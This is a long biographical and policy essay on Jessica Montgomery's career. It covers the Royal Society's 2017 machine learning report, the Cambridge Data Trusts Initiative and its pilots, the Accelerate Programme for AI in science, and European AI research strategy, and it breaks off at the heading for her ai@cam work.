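# Jessica Montgomery: from Royal Society science policy to directing ai@cam

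## From Parliament to the Royal Society's machine learning project

Jessica Montgomery is a British science policy specialist. She directs ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's mission for artificial intelligence (AI) that serves science, citizens and society. She previously worked for the House of Commons and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. Most of her work has been bringing scientific evidence to policymakers. Much of it appears under the name of an institution or committee, so identifying her contributions takes some care.

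The order of Montgomery's posts is clear, but their exact dates are less certain. Her ai@cam biography goes back to her time as a Senior Clerk at the House of Commons but gives no dates. One of the committees she advised there, Business, Innovation and Skills, had that name only between 2009 and 2016, so she worked there for at least part of that period. She then became a senior policy adviser at the Royal Society. The earliest document that shows her there is the Society's April 2017 report on machine learning, from a project that began in November 2015. She was still writing for the Society in February 2019, but MyData's *Jessica Montgomery*, a biography for a 2020 conference, describes that work in the past tense. At Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, she became executive director of the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, which trains and supports researchers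 who use AI in their own fields. She still leads it alongside ai@cam, which grew out of a university review in 2022.

A Commons clerk is a permanent official who serves MPs of every party. Clerks advise on the rules of the House, and many run select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine a government department or a subject. When a committee opens an inquiry, its clerks typically draft the terms of reference, find witnesses, brief members before hearings and prepare a draft report for the chair. The MPs decide on the conclusions. Besides the Business, Innovation and Skills Committee, Montgomery advised the committees on Transport, Science and Technology, and Regulatory Reform, and she managed inquiries into science and policy questions. The Regulatory Reform Committee checked the orders that ministers used to reduce the burden of existing legislation.

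### How the Society made its report

The Royal Society's process for producing policy reports would be familiar to a parliamentary clerk. A working group of experts oversees the project and is responsible for the content, staff organise the evidence and help produce the text, outside reviewers check it, and the Society's Council approves it. The appendix to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) lists the contributors and their roles. Peter Donnelly, a statistician who ran a human genetics centre at Oxford, chaired a working group with thirteen other members, including the Cambridge machine learning professor Zoubin Ghahramani and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Four reviewers assessed the technical content and presentation, but the Society did not ask them to endorse the recommendations.

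The staff list gives Montgomery's title as "Senior Policy Adviser and Project Lead", below Claire Craig, the Director of Science Policy, and Natasha McCarthy, the head of data policy. The title indicates that she led the project among the staff, but not that the recommendations were hers. According to her biography, she established and led the Society's wider AI programme. Others did some of the groundwork for the machine learning project before or alongside her. The Society held a conference on the subject in May 2015, and the appendix credits several earlier staff, including another senior policy adviser who left in the month of the launch.

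Neil Lawrence, another member of the group, became a regular collaborator of Montgomery's. When the project began he was Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Sheffield. In September 2016 he also became Director of Machine Learning at Amazon, and in 2019 he moved to Cambridge as its first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. Other members also took industry posts while the group was sitting. Yee-Whye Teh of Oxford joined DeepMind in August 2016, and Ghahramani became chief scientist at Uber in March 2017. Members declared their interests and sat as individuals, and the group also included a law professor and a cognitive scientist. Still, a fair share of those advising on how to regulate machine learning had a stake in companies that used it.

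### What the public thought

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples and data instead of following rules written in advance. The Society hired the polling company Ipsos MORI, which interviewed 978 people at home across the UK in January and February 2016. Only 9% had heard of "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew a fair amount or more about it. But 89% recognised at least one of eight applications the interviewers described, and 76% had heard of computers that can recognise speech and answer questions.

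Nine in ten people could not name the subject, so a survey could reveal little about their views on it. The Society therefore added a public dialogue, a structured discussion in which members of the public hear evidence, deliberate, and set out their hopes, concerns and conditions for a technology. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes how it worked. In March 2016, groups in London and Birmingham each met on a Friday evening and all day Saturday. Two shorter evening groups brought together technologically literate people in Oxford and people in Huddersfield who relied heavily on services such as health care and employment support. Members of the Society's working group took part in the dialogue. Afterwards, 244 people signed up to an online community, with five weeks of activities spread over three months.

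People's views depended on what machine learning was used for. Participants saw the most to gain in health, so long as human doctors stayed involved, and nobody could see the point of poetry written by a machine. Everyone supported algorithms that look for fraud, but many hesitated over one that would warn them about their own spending. Participants would tolerate robots in social care if this freed carers to spend more time with patients. Driverless cars could give independence to people who cannot drive, but participants wanted the cars to pass tests on icy roads and in heavy rain first.

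Ipsos MORI found that people reached these verdicts by considering what the users of the technology intended, who would benefit, whether the task needed machine learning at all, whether it displaced valuable human contact, and how serious the consequences would be if the machine decided on its own. Participants also often raised employment, although it was not on the facilitators' agenda.

The Royal Society concluded that the public had no single view of machine learning and judged it by application. That is probably right, but the design of the public dialogue contributed to this result. The organisers introduced the technology through eight case studies, one for each field, and participants then reasoned field by field. They found regulation hard to discuss, which Ipsos MORI attributed partly to the time spent on separate applications. To the extent that they had a preference, they favoured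 one or more independent regulators, funded by government but at arm's length from it. The dialogue is good evidence of which uses worried people and why, but it offers little evidence of what kind of law they would have wanted.

### The recommendations

The Royal Society asked the government for a new wave of "open data for machine learning", meaning public-sector data in forms that software can analyse, supported by new open standards. For data too sensitive to release, it proposed agreements that would give named users access under binding legal limits, and it cited UK Biobank, the large store of health data for research, as a working example. It also wanted data from publicly funded research to be open by default, and funders to pay for the work of preparing it.

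The proposals on skills ran from school to professorships. Schools should teach the main ideas of machine learning within five years. The government should consider funding master's courses for people already working in other sectors, and should treat machine learning as a priority when it allocated the roughly 1,000 extra PhD places it had just announced. Universities needed to find ways to keep their leading researchers, urgently. (The working group had its own examples of the pull of industry.)

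The Society found that uptake of machine learning among businesses was patchy. It wanted the government's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund to set problems in areas such as manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, law and energy, and it wanted the public bodies that advise small firms to know enough about data to help them.

The advice on society was more uneven. The Society made two concrete recommendations, that large research programmes include money for public engagement and that postgraduates in machine learning be trained in ethics. On work, it reviewed widely varying forecasts, including one that up to 30% of UK jobs might be open to automation by the 2030s, and judged that no single study had captured how the change would unfold. It then recommended that "society" give urgent consideration to sharing the benefits. This did not require any institution to act, so it was a weak answer to the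 worry that participants had raised without prompting.

The research agenda connects better with what the public had said. The Society picked out seven areas where technical progress would affect public confidence: interpretability, robustness, privacy, fairness, causality, human-machine interaction, and security. A hospital model shows why interpretability made the list. It predicted the risk of death or complications from pneumonia, and it rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk. In the data they did survive more often, because doctors had treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the score without examining how the model produced it would have given those patients less care. The Society put this agenda to researchers in 2016 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to NIPS's *People and machines*, the roboticist Sabine Hauert, another member of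 the working group, presented the dialogue, and Ghahramani spoke on research that could answer social concerns.

### No governance for machine learning "per se"

In the recommendation that has mattered most since, the Royal Society advised that it was "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se" and that specific problems should be handled in the sector where they arise.

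The argument begins with a distinction between data and algorithms. Data governance means the laws, institutions and norms that determine who may collect, use and share data, and for what purposes. The Society did want a new framework for this, and was already working with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, to study what form it should take. If a lender wants to use a set of records to decide on mortgages, a data governance body should ask whether that use is acceptable, regardless of whether the lender's software uses decision trees or neural networks, two methods of machine learning. Whether the trained system must be able to explain itself, or needs a human to check it, is a separate question, and the Society expected the answer to vary by setting.

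The Royal Society argued against a general framework for governing machine learning because the algorithms are computer programs, and nobody would propose one system of governance for all uses of programming. Most uses are harmless, such as cutting a warehouse's energy bill or recommending a product. Where a use is dangerous, there is usually a body that already knows the field. Transport bodies understand vehicle testing, medical regulators know how to validate a diagnostic tool, and financial regulators know lending.

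The Society objected to one overarching framework for machine learning, but it accepted that some sectors had no suitable mechanism, that existing laws predated many of these applications, and that some uses might need new rules. The World Economic Forum (2017) published an account in which the Society "vetoes" regulation specific to machine learning, which slightly overstates the Society's position.

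In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers, made the opposite case in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, calling for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. As a result, people harmed by AI can have nowhere to seek redress, and may not know that an AI system was involved. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have less power and are badly placed to spot design faults.

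That last point is the hardest to reconcile with the 2017 position. The Society was writing about what it called narrow AI, systems that each learn a particular function, and it looked only five to ten years ahead. A medical regulator can examine a cancer-screening tool. But when hospitals, banks and schools all build on the same general-purpose model, the company that trained it belongs to none of their sectors, and each sector's regulator oversees only how the model is used there. Many people also focus on the organisation using the system. When the 2016 survey asked who should answer for an error, the most common choice was the organisation that the operator and the machine work for (32%).

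The Society's other arguments have less force against the general laws that people now propose, which do not treat all software alike. The committee wants bans on the most dangerous uses and rules proportionate to risk for the rest. The European Union already has such a law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and the rest, which the law leaves unregulated. The recommendation engine and the warehouse would mostly fall into the last group. A separate chapter of the law covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025.

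Putting this into practice has been slow, and here the Society's doubts about an unwieldy framework look better founded. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following harmonised technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU law already regulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) describes the Act as overregulation and the amendment as "more cosmetic than real", a way for the EU to buy time.

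Britain still largely follows the advice of 2017, though with less confidence. It has no general AI statute and relies on regulators in areas such as data protection, competition and product safety. In September 2026 a government spokesperson warned against assuming that this would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the G20 countries should reach agreement before Britain introduces an AI Bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). There is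 no timetable for a bill. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has since defended the sector-based system and called compulsory independent checks before release "counter-productive" (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

### The Society's later AI programme

After the report, the Society widened the work into a programme on AI, with policy projects, more public dialogue and meetings with academies abroad. In 2018 it joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in a workshop on what AI might mean for equality, transparency and democracy. Montgomery wrote it up in a signed post for the Royal Society in February 2019. She introduced the post as some of the key points from the discussions and did not identify any opinions as her own. She chose and arranged the points, but the claims may have come from any of the participants.

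Some of the post continues the 2017 report. A system can produce unfair results even from accurate data when that data reflects an unequal society, for instance in recruitment. The remedies she listed included documentation that tells users what a dataset is suitable for, and teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the field.

Researchers discussing transparency use words such as "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely and interchangeably. In the post, Montgomery suggested that the lack of a fixed definition might help if it pushed researchers to ask different groups what they needed to understand about a system. Most writers on the subject treat it as a defect. Her suggestion reads more like an argument than a record of a meeting, and it fits the public dialogue she had worked on, but the post gives no firm evidence that it was her personal view.

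The passage on democracy shifts the focus away from the usual worry about false news and filter bubbles. Better information alone would not repair political debate, because emotion and social ties also shape how people vote. Democracy depends on courts, schools and hospitals as much as on the press and elections, so the post raises the question of how AI could support these institutions. It also includes a call for places, both online and offline, where people from different backgrounds can work together as citizens on something they share.

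## The Data Trusts Initiative

The Royal Society's machine learning report left the rules for data to a separate study with the British Academy, also published in 2017. That study called for shared principles, above all human flourishing, and for a new body to steward data governance as a whole. In contrast to these top-down proposals, the Data Trusts Initiative, one of Montgomery's first projects at Cambridge, took a bottom-up approach. It aimed to create organisations through which people could decide together who may use data about them.

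Someone who signs up for an online service can usually accept a long list of terms or go without. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021) argued in its second working paper that consent asks too much of people, because most have neither the time nor the bargaining power to negotiate. Consent also treats sharing data as a private decision, although data about one person may reveal something about relatives or neighbours. European law gives people rights to obtain, erase or move their data, but using these rights takes knowledge and persistence, and one person's request has little influence.

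Meanwhile, data that could do some good goes unused. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then managed health data in England, announced that it would collect coded records from general practitioners (GPs) for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital paused the programme. By January 2023 three million people were withholding their NHS data, according to Devaney (2023), a health lawyer at the University of Manchester. Opt-out rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out. Researchers therefore have fewer records, and those that remain no longer match the population.

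### How a data trust would work

In a data trust, a trustee manages data, or rights over data, for a group of people and owes them a legal duty of loyalty. English law has long let one person manage land or money for another on these terms. The Initiative took its precedent for pooling from nineteenth-century land societies, whose members pooled their money to buy freehold land and so gained the vote.

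In a hypothetical example, 20,000 patients in one city are willing to let researchers use their GP records, but only on certain conditions. They first agree on the trust's purpose, such as medical research that benefits NHS patients, with no use for insurance or marketing. Each patient then places legal rights over their records, such as access and erasure, in the trust and becomes one of its beneficiaries. Because patients transfer rights rather than the records themselves, the records could stay at the surgery.

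A drug company now asks for prescription data to study the side effects of an asthma medicine. The trustee checks the request against the purpose of the trust and negotiates for all 20,000 patients at once. The trustee might require the company to analyse the data inside a secure system and publish the results, or might refuse the request. In a response to the European Commission's draft law on data sharing, the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) presented this pooled negotiation as its answer to take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

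If patients suspect that the trustee has favoured the company, they can go to court, where the trustee has to show that it acted with loyalty, prudence and impartiality. A court can also appoint a caretaker if the trustee fails in its duties.

The rules for leaving a trust are the least developed part of the scheme. Members should be able to move to another trust when their views change, but departures could destabilise the trust they leave. The Data Trusts Initiative's *Developing a data trusts research agenda* (2021) lists this among the tensions still to resolve. For example, a trustee who has promised a research team five years of records cannot easily keep that promise if members can leave at any time.

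The usual alternative is for each patient to decide alone. The University of Warwick's *About the Project* explains that birth cohort studies, which follow children from before or soon after birth, typically ask for one broad consent at the start and give participants the right to withdraw. A contract between the surgery and the company would bind those two organisations, but patients would normally have no part in negotiating it and little power to enforce it.

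People have used the term "data trust" for arrangements that lack most of these features. In Toronto, the developer Sidewalk Labs proposed an "urban data trust" in which a public authority would govern data collected from the city's infrastructure. The plan did not resolve residents' worries about surveillance and consent, and the project failed. The Initiative cited the proposal as a case of others co-opting the term.

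### The Initiative and its papers

Neil Lawrence and Sylvie Delacroix, then a professor at the University of Birmingham, published their proposal for bottom-up data trusts in 2019. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* distinguished their proposal, in which people pool their own rights, from the trusts the institute itself hoped to bring about. In September 2019 Delacroix and Lawrence organised a workshop in Cambridge with Julian Huppert, who ran the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College. *Data Trusts* (2019), the Alan Turing Institute and Intellectual Forum's note of the workshop, credits Montgomery with "support".

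A year later the University of Cambridge launched the Initiative, with Lawrence and Delacroix as co-chairs and money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds work on AI and data. Montgomery became director of the Initiative, which was meant to find out whether the co-chairs' theory worked.

Three working papers came out under the Initiative's name. Montgomery's staff page at the University of Cambridge lists them among her publications, but the second and third say that they summarise workshops and do not record an agreed position. The first (Data Trusts Initiative, 2020) followed a workshop in November 2020 and set out open questions about the form and function of data trusts. The second compared countries and found that trusts depend on the rights people already have, and that some places without English-style trust law have substitutes. In Quebec, for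 example, founders can set up a trust for a purpose, such as protecting a shared interest, without naming individual beneficiaries.

The third paper introduced seven research projects, for which the University of Cambridge had offered grants of up to £15,000 each. Their subjects included a city data trust for Graz in Austria, a model founding document for Quebec and a technical system of personal data accounts. Two projects, one on a small coastal town and the other on long-term health studies, led to pilots.

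Montgomery's co-written papers apply data trusts to particular settings. *From Research Data Ethics Principles to Practice* (Delacroix and Montgomery, 2021) dealt with scientific research. It argued that AI could speed up discovery, but that researchers need access to data under arrangements that respect both the benefits and the risks to individuals and communities, and it offered data trusts as a tool for this. *Democratising the Digital Revolution*, a 2020 chapter she wrote with Delacroix and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, treated data governance as a democratic question. A 2021 piece with Lawrence linked data trusts to citizen dialogue, the method of her Royal Society project. The link makes sense because the 2016 public dialogue asked people what they would accept but left the decisions to others, whereas members of a data trust would have a continuing say in them.

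The same group took the idea to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that commissions work on AI policy. Lawrence led its data trusts project with Seongtak Oh of South Korea's National Information Society Agency, according to GPAI's interim report for 2021. Montgomery was an "Invited Specialist" at GPAI, and Lawrence's research group helped define the project's scope, according to ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative*. Her individual contribution is hard to separate from the group's.

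The Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, reviewed working projects around the world. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* reports that these projects typically claimed four or five of the six core functions of a data trust. Many had built a platform for pooling data, with safeguards around its use. The clear gap between theory and practice was the role of the trustee, which distinguishes a data trust from other well-run data services.

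### Three pilots

In July 2021 the Initiative invited proposals for real data trusts. Applicants from any country could request up to £100,000–150,000, according to the University of Cambridge's *Who can apply for funding from the Data Trusts Initiative?*, and recipients had to spend or return the money by the end of 2022. Proposals had to provide for collective action, an independent trustee, and safeguards that a court could enforce. The Initiative backed three pilots, but none appears to have become a working data trust.

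In Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick planned a trust through which residents would decide how to use local data. Gardner (2022), announcing the first two pilots for the university, listed the trust's concerns as local planning, the environment, health, wellbeing and net zero. This remit is very wide for a new institution, and it does not establish which data residents had rights over.

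The Born in Scotland pilot concerned the health, administrative and social data of pregnant women and their children in a birth cohort study. Jessica Bell, a legal scholar at Warwick, led it with partners at the University of Edinburgh and the Association for Young People's Health. One attraction of a data trust was that children, whose parents enrol them, might gain a say in how their data were used as they grew up. By July 2023 the team had produced a blog, an animation and an infographic, according to the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*. Three years after the launch, Born in Scotland in the 2020s' *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invited up to 15 members of the cohort to a focus group, where researchers would ask whether they would trust a data trust with their health data. Bell (2025), in *Data Trusts for Health Research*, described work on participants' preferences,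 involving young people and training professional trustees.

Devaney led the third pilot, the GP Data Trust, which grew out of the NHS opt-outs. The team surveyed and interviewed people who had opted out, spoke to GPs and campaigners, and held two focus groups with the Patients Association. It then built a portal where people could control how researchers used their records, and tested it with two more groups. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* reports broad support for such a system but identifies health data literacy as the biggest obstacle, because people would need an education programme before they could take control. This result is awkward because the case for a trustee was that most people lack the time and knowledge to manage their data, yet the portal gave much of that work back to them.

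By 2026 the Initiative looks dormant, although it does not seem to have announced a closure. As of August, its University of Cambridge news page had no news after the launch of the first pilots in March 2022. A third-party copy of its blog index, at checksite.ru, ends in October 2022 with a post by the Brixham team. Bell dates the Scottish pilot's funding to 2021–2025, so some work continued after the public activity stopped. The McGovern Foundation has since backed Delacroix's new Centre for Data Futures in London. King's College London's *Centre for Data Futures secures prestigious Patrick J. McGovern Foundation grant funding* (2024) describes a "data empowerment clinic" where groups that want to build such institutions can learn from one another.

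### Law, members, money and power

A trust must hold something, and it is uncertain whether data rights qualify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation neither forbids nor clearly permits a third party to exercise these rights for someone else, although it does let people authorise a non-profit body to seek remedies on their behalf. The Initiative funded a team that included Delacroix to study the question. In the United States, federal law gives people few data rights to pool in the first place.

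One reply is to use a different legal form. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), the main scholarly article from the GP pilot, proposed a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity with its own legal personality. Its altruistic purpose suited participants who wanted the benefits of research to return to the NHS. But the charity's trustees must further its purposes, which is a different duty from loyalty to each patient. The second working paper had already warned that a trustee acting for one person would behave differently from one acting for a community. The charity is probably the more practical design, but it loses some of what made the original idea distinctive.

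It is also unclear whether people would join. The Patient Information Forum reports that most participants in the GP pilot's focus groups liked the idea of a legal trust and wanted patients among its trustees. They also wanted continuing control, in some cases over each use of their data. The groups were small and made up of people who had agreed to spend time discussing health data, so their support is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Membership of a trust also requires lasting interest, whereas people opted out through a single decision made in alarm. If only interested people join, researchers will have another skewed sample.

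No pilot settled who would pay the trustee. All three began on philanthropic money, and the Initiative listed business models as an open question from the start. Data users could pay, as they do at Driver's Seat, a cooperative of gig workers that sells local governments information about travel patterns. This is difficult in health, where Patient Safety Learning's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Pilot Study* (2023) found that patients mostly supported research but often disliked the idea of companies profiting from their data. A trustee who depends on fees also has a reason to approve requests for data. UK Biobank, a charitable company with 500,000 volunteers, shows that a large, broadly similar institution can last, though it relies on participants' consent and does not pool their legal rights.

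The NHS opt-outs are the best evidence that a trust could bargain with a powerful organisation. After a million patients withdrew, NHS Digital stopped its programme and promised to redesign it. Redhead and colleagues treat this as an exception to the rule that people are rarely able to negotiate over their data. But NHS Digital was a public body that needed public confidence, and it had no other source for those patients' records. A social media company with hundreds of millions of users could lose 20,000 of them with little effect. A trust would have leverage against such a firm only if it grew very large, or if the law obliged the firm to respond when a trustee exercised all its members' rights at once. It is still unsettled whether a trustee may do that.

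## AI for scientific research at Cambridge and in Europe

Montgomery became executive director of the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery on 14 September 2020, according to the programme's website, Accelerate Science. This was her other early post at Cambridge, and it dealt with a different obstacle: many scientists have plenty of data but cannot use machine learning to analyse it.

### The Accelerate Programme

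A biologist may have thousands of microscope images and a clear question about them, but no training in machine learning, no engineer to turn a rough script into working software, and no colleague to say when a method is wrong. Lawrence and Montgomery (2021), in *Welcome to Accelerate Science*, worried that such researchers end up "reinventing the wheel or chasing phantoms". They compared the problem to one that Cambridge faced in the 1930s, when scientists needed more calculations than people could do by hand. The university responded by founding the Mathematical Laboratory, now the Department of Computer Science and Technology, which hosts the Accelerate Programme.

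Schmidt Sciences, formerly Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds the programme. DeepMind offered guest lectures and the chance to apply for internships. The University of Cambridge names Neil Lawrence as the programme's director. The titles suggest that he set the academic direction while Montgomery ran the programme, but the two sign its main statements together, and by 2025 she was signing as director.

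The original plan, in the University of Cambridge's *New programme to accelerate AI research capability at Cambridge*, was for four early-career specialists to train 160 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers over five years, starting with 32 in the first. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 1,500, according to the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery's *Donor Report* (2025), with over 700 that year alone. Its main courses were:

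| Course | Participants in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Python for Science (self-paced) | over 500 registrations to date |
| Machine Learning Academy (one year) | 36 |
| Machine Learning and the Physical World | 50 |
| Large Language Models for Science | 197, in six sessions |
| Diffusion Models for Science | 92, in three sessions |
| Publishing and Packaging Code | 57 |
| Hands-On AI workshops | over 100 |

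Most of the growth seems to have come from short courses. The year-long academy, which is closest to the training originally planned, still has an intake of about the size planned for the first year.

Researchers often first encounter the programme through its courses. They may then go to the AI Clinic, where machine learning engineers help with code and models or advise on whether AI suits the research question. In 2025 the engineers worked with 100 research projects from 44 departments and institutions. The programme also gives grants and engineering support to new collaborations, and that year it chose 15 from 100 applications. Workshops and an annual summit connect these researchers with others in Britain and Europe.

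ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* puts the numbers trained at over 750 for the year and over 2,000 in all. (The 700 and the 750 cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. In ai@cam's headline figures, the 750 also includes people on entrepreneurship courses.)

### From a research question to a result

Boris Bolliet, a Cambridge physicist, received a grant in 2024 to investigate whether AI agents could do a cosmologist's data analysis. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code, checks the results and changes its plan. Bolliet's system, CMBAgent, can reproduce advanced analyses in minutes instead of hours.

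In November 2025 CMBAgent won a competition on weak lensing at the NeurIPS conference. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images as gravity bends their light, and cosmologists use it to map matter in the universe. Bolliet has also developed Denario, which covers a research project from the first idea to writing and reviewing the paper. With further funding he turned the work into a platform for other researchers. ai@cam reports that nearly 100 people in 13 disciplines have tested it. A company has also grown out of it.

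The competition is good evidence that the system works, because everyone attempted the same problem. It shows skill at a set task rather than a discovery about the universe. It is also unclear how much Accelerate contributed to the success, since Bolliet has also had support from Google.

The programme's totals are weaker evidence than this. They show demand, as waiting lists for the language model workshop regularly passed 100. But someone who registers for a self-paced course may never finish it, and only 17% of the researchers who had contact with the programme in 2025 took part in two or more activities. People who sign up might also have learned the methods without the programme. Even the success stories can leave out the research findings. Jacob Forward, a history PhD student who joined a study group, used AI to explore 20 million words of presidential speeches in hours, when reading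 them would have taken ten months. The programme reports the time he saved but not what he learned about the presidents.

A better test would follow the teams that won grants and the applicants who narrowly missed out, and compare their research a few years later. Hongyu Zhou, one of the programme's researchers, has been well placed to do this. Zhou won public funding to study how different kinds of grant shape early careers, using the records of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder.

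The current funding cycle ends in 2026. One of the programme's priorities for the year was to find money to keep its engineers, who run the Clinic, help teach the courses and support the funded projects. In July 2026 ai@cam said the training would continue for the rest of the year, but made no commitment beyond that.

### An agenda from 2023

Accelerate mostly teaches existing methods, while *AI for Science: An Emerging Agenda* (2023) discusses which methods scientists still lacked. The paper has five authors: Philipp Berens and Ulrike von Luxburg of Tübingen, Kyle Cranmer of Wisconsin–Madison, Lawrence and Montgomery. It lists them alphabetically, so the order does not show who wrote what. The five had organised Dagstuhl Seminar 22382 at a German computer science centre in September 2022, and they credit the ideas to its speakers and participants. One of the 32 people listed was Stuart Feldman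 of Schmidt Futures, which supported the work.

The seminar was about combining mechanistic and data-driven models. For example, to predict how a landscape will change as the climate warms, a mechanistic model would start from known causes, such as the equations for how water evaporates. A data-driven model would learn from past images and weather measurements which conditions go with which vegetation, without explaining why.

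The mechanistic model leaves things out because nobody has equations for all the biology. The data-driven model has learned only from the past climate, and may go badly wrong in a heatwave hotter than any on record. In a hybrid model, scientists build in the equations they trust and let machine learning fill in the rest, so the model's predictions have to stay within the laws of physics.

When models are joined, errors in one can also pass to the other. In one project, researchers labelled 90,000 trees in satellite images and trained a system to count trees across the West African Sahara and Sahel. They then estimated how much carbon the trees store, using equations that relate a tree's dimensions to its mass. An equation that suits one kind of tree cover may be slightly wrong for another, and small errors for each tree add up to a large error across a country.

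The agenda has three themes. One is building AI systems for science, which means better simulations, ways of encoding what scientists already know, and methods that can tell a cause from a coincidence. For example, a system trained to spot collapsed lungs had instead learned to spot the tube that doctors insert to treat them. The pneumonia model in the Royal Society's report similarly mistook the effects of treatment for facts about the illness. The agenda also calls for models that state how uncertain they are and err on the side of caution, because an overconfident result can mislead researchers.

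Another theme is combining human and machine intelligence. Experts often have intuitions about a system that they have never written down, and software needs a way to draw on them. The authors hoped for "scientific sidekicks", AI assistants that could work out a researcher's goals even when the researcher could not state them clearly.

The last theme is practice and adoption. The paper calls for shared toolkits, guides to which method suits which problem, training, and career rewards for people who work between disciplines or write software that others use. It also recommends that machine learning researchers start from what scientists need. Some had built working models that simulate ice sheets faster, but it was not clear that these met a research need. This theme is closest to Montgomery's job, and the paper cites Accelerate as an example of it.

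### What research agents have changed

The paper came out in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, and does not discuss large language models. It predicted that sidekicks would need insights from cognitive science and from studies of how teams make decisions. Similar systems arrived sooner, built on language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reviews language-model agents that search the literature, propose and rank hypotheses, run code and revise their plans. Denario does much of this too. The 2023 paper mostly described how AI might help with a project that a person was running, whereas a researcher can now set a goal and hand over much of the computational work.

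Agents have also weakened the paper's assumption that scientists outside machine learning need toolkits and guides before they can use it. An agent can choose a method, write the code and fix it when it breaks, so the case for teaching every scientist to program is weaker than it was in 2020. Accelerate has partly adapted by running a popular workshop on how language models work and where they fail.

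The argument for combining models has held up better. In the 2000s, Ross King led the work on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory. He argues that an AI scientist must combine neural networks with logic, probability and simulation, because a purely statistical system may predict without explaining. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Paris reached a similar view at a workshop that Accelerate hosted in November 2025. They listed problems they did not expect larger models or more computing power to solve, such as telling causes from statistical artefacts and working with incomplete data.

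Checking matters more now than in 2023. King warns that agents can invent references, run a simulation of the wrong model, or produce a correct statistical analysis that answers the wrong question. A researcher who could not have done the analysis without the agent will find these mistakes hard to catch. That is probably the best remaining argument for Accelerate's courses. Mistakes are even more serious in a laboratory, where a wrong command can damage equipment or hurt someone.

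*Beyond Quantification*, a 2025 paper by Delacroix, Montgomery, Lawrence and twelve others, qualifies what the 2023 paper said about uncertainty. It argues that a percentage cannot express every kind of doubt that matters in professional work. One of its examples is a doctor deciding whether to record possible domestic abuse. It proposes that the members of each profession work out together how AI systems should express such doubts.

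It is less clear how long scientists will need to supply the questions and the intuition. In August 2026 King judged that no system matched the breadth and independence of a first-rate scientist, and that people still usually chose the field, the instruments and the measure of success. Agents are improving so quickly that this may soon change. Progress on the institutional problems is slower. According to the 2023 paper, universities give too little recognition to the engineering work behind AI research, and three years later Accelerate was still looking for money to keep its engineers.

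### Montgomery's work on European strategy

Before the Dagstuhl seminar, Montgomery had worked on a broader European plan, *Creating a European AI Powerhouse* (2021). It was the strategic research agenda of ELISE, an EU-funded consortium of AI research centres that grew out of ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. The agenda set out what ELISE would study and what support it wanted from policymakers. It covered trustworthy AI in general, with science as one use among many. FCAI's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres publishes strategic research agenda* lists the agenda's main areas as security and privacy, explainable AI, trustworthiness and certification, the integration of AI across systems, and ethics and social impact. Several of these were also on the Royal Society's 2017 list of research topics.

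ELISE names Montgomery first among five people who helped produce the agenda, together with the leaders of its research programmes. The others include Lawrence and Samuel Kaski of Aalto University, who later presented the "sidekick" idea at Dagstuhl. She probably drew the researchers' contributions together, much as she had at the Royal Society, but the credit does not describe her role. An update in May 2023 tied the research more closely to the EU's "missions", its large goals in areas such as climate and cancer. The consortium's funding ended in August 2024, according to ELLIS's *ELISE*.

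Montgomery edited a report on funding and governance for AI in science that the European Commission published in 2025. It drew on a workshop in Belgium, a survey of national policymakers and desk research. That May, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery and ELLIS also brought together 40 researchers, policymakers and AI practitioners to advise the Commission on its strategy for AI in science. The Commission's *A European Strategy for AI in Science*, published that October, centres on RAISE, a virtual institute that will pool AI resources and help to attract researchers. Accelerate told its donor that the May workshop "fed directly" into the Commission's strategy documents. That may well be true, but many European researchers wanted more computing power, data and funding, so the workshop's own influence is hard to trace.

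## Planning and directing ai@cam

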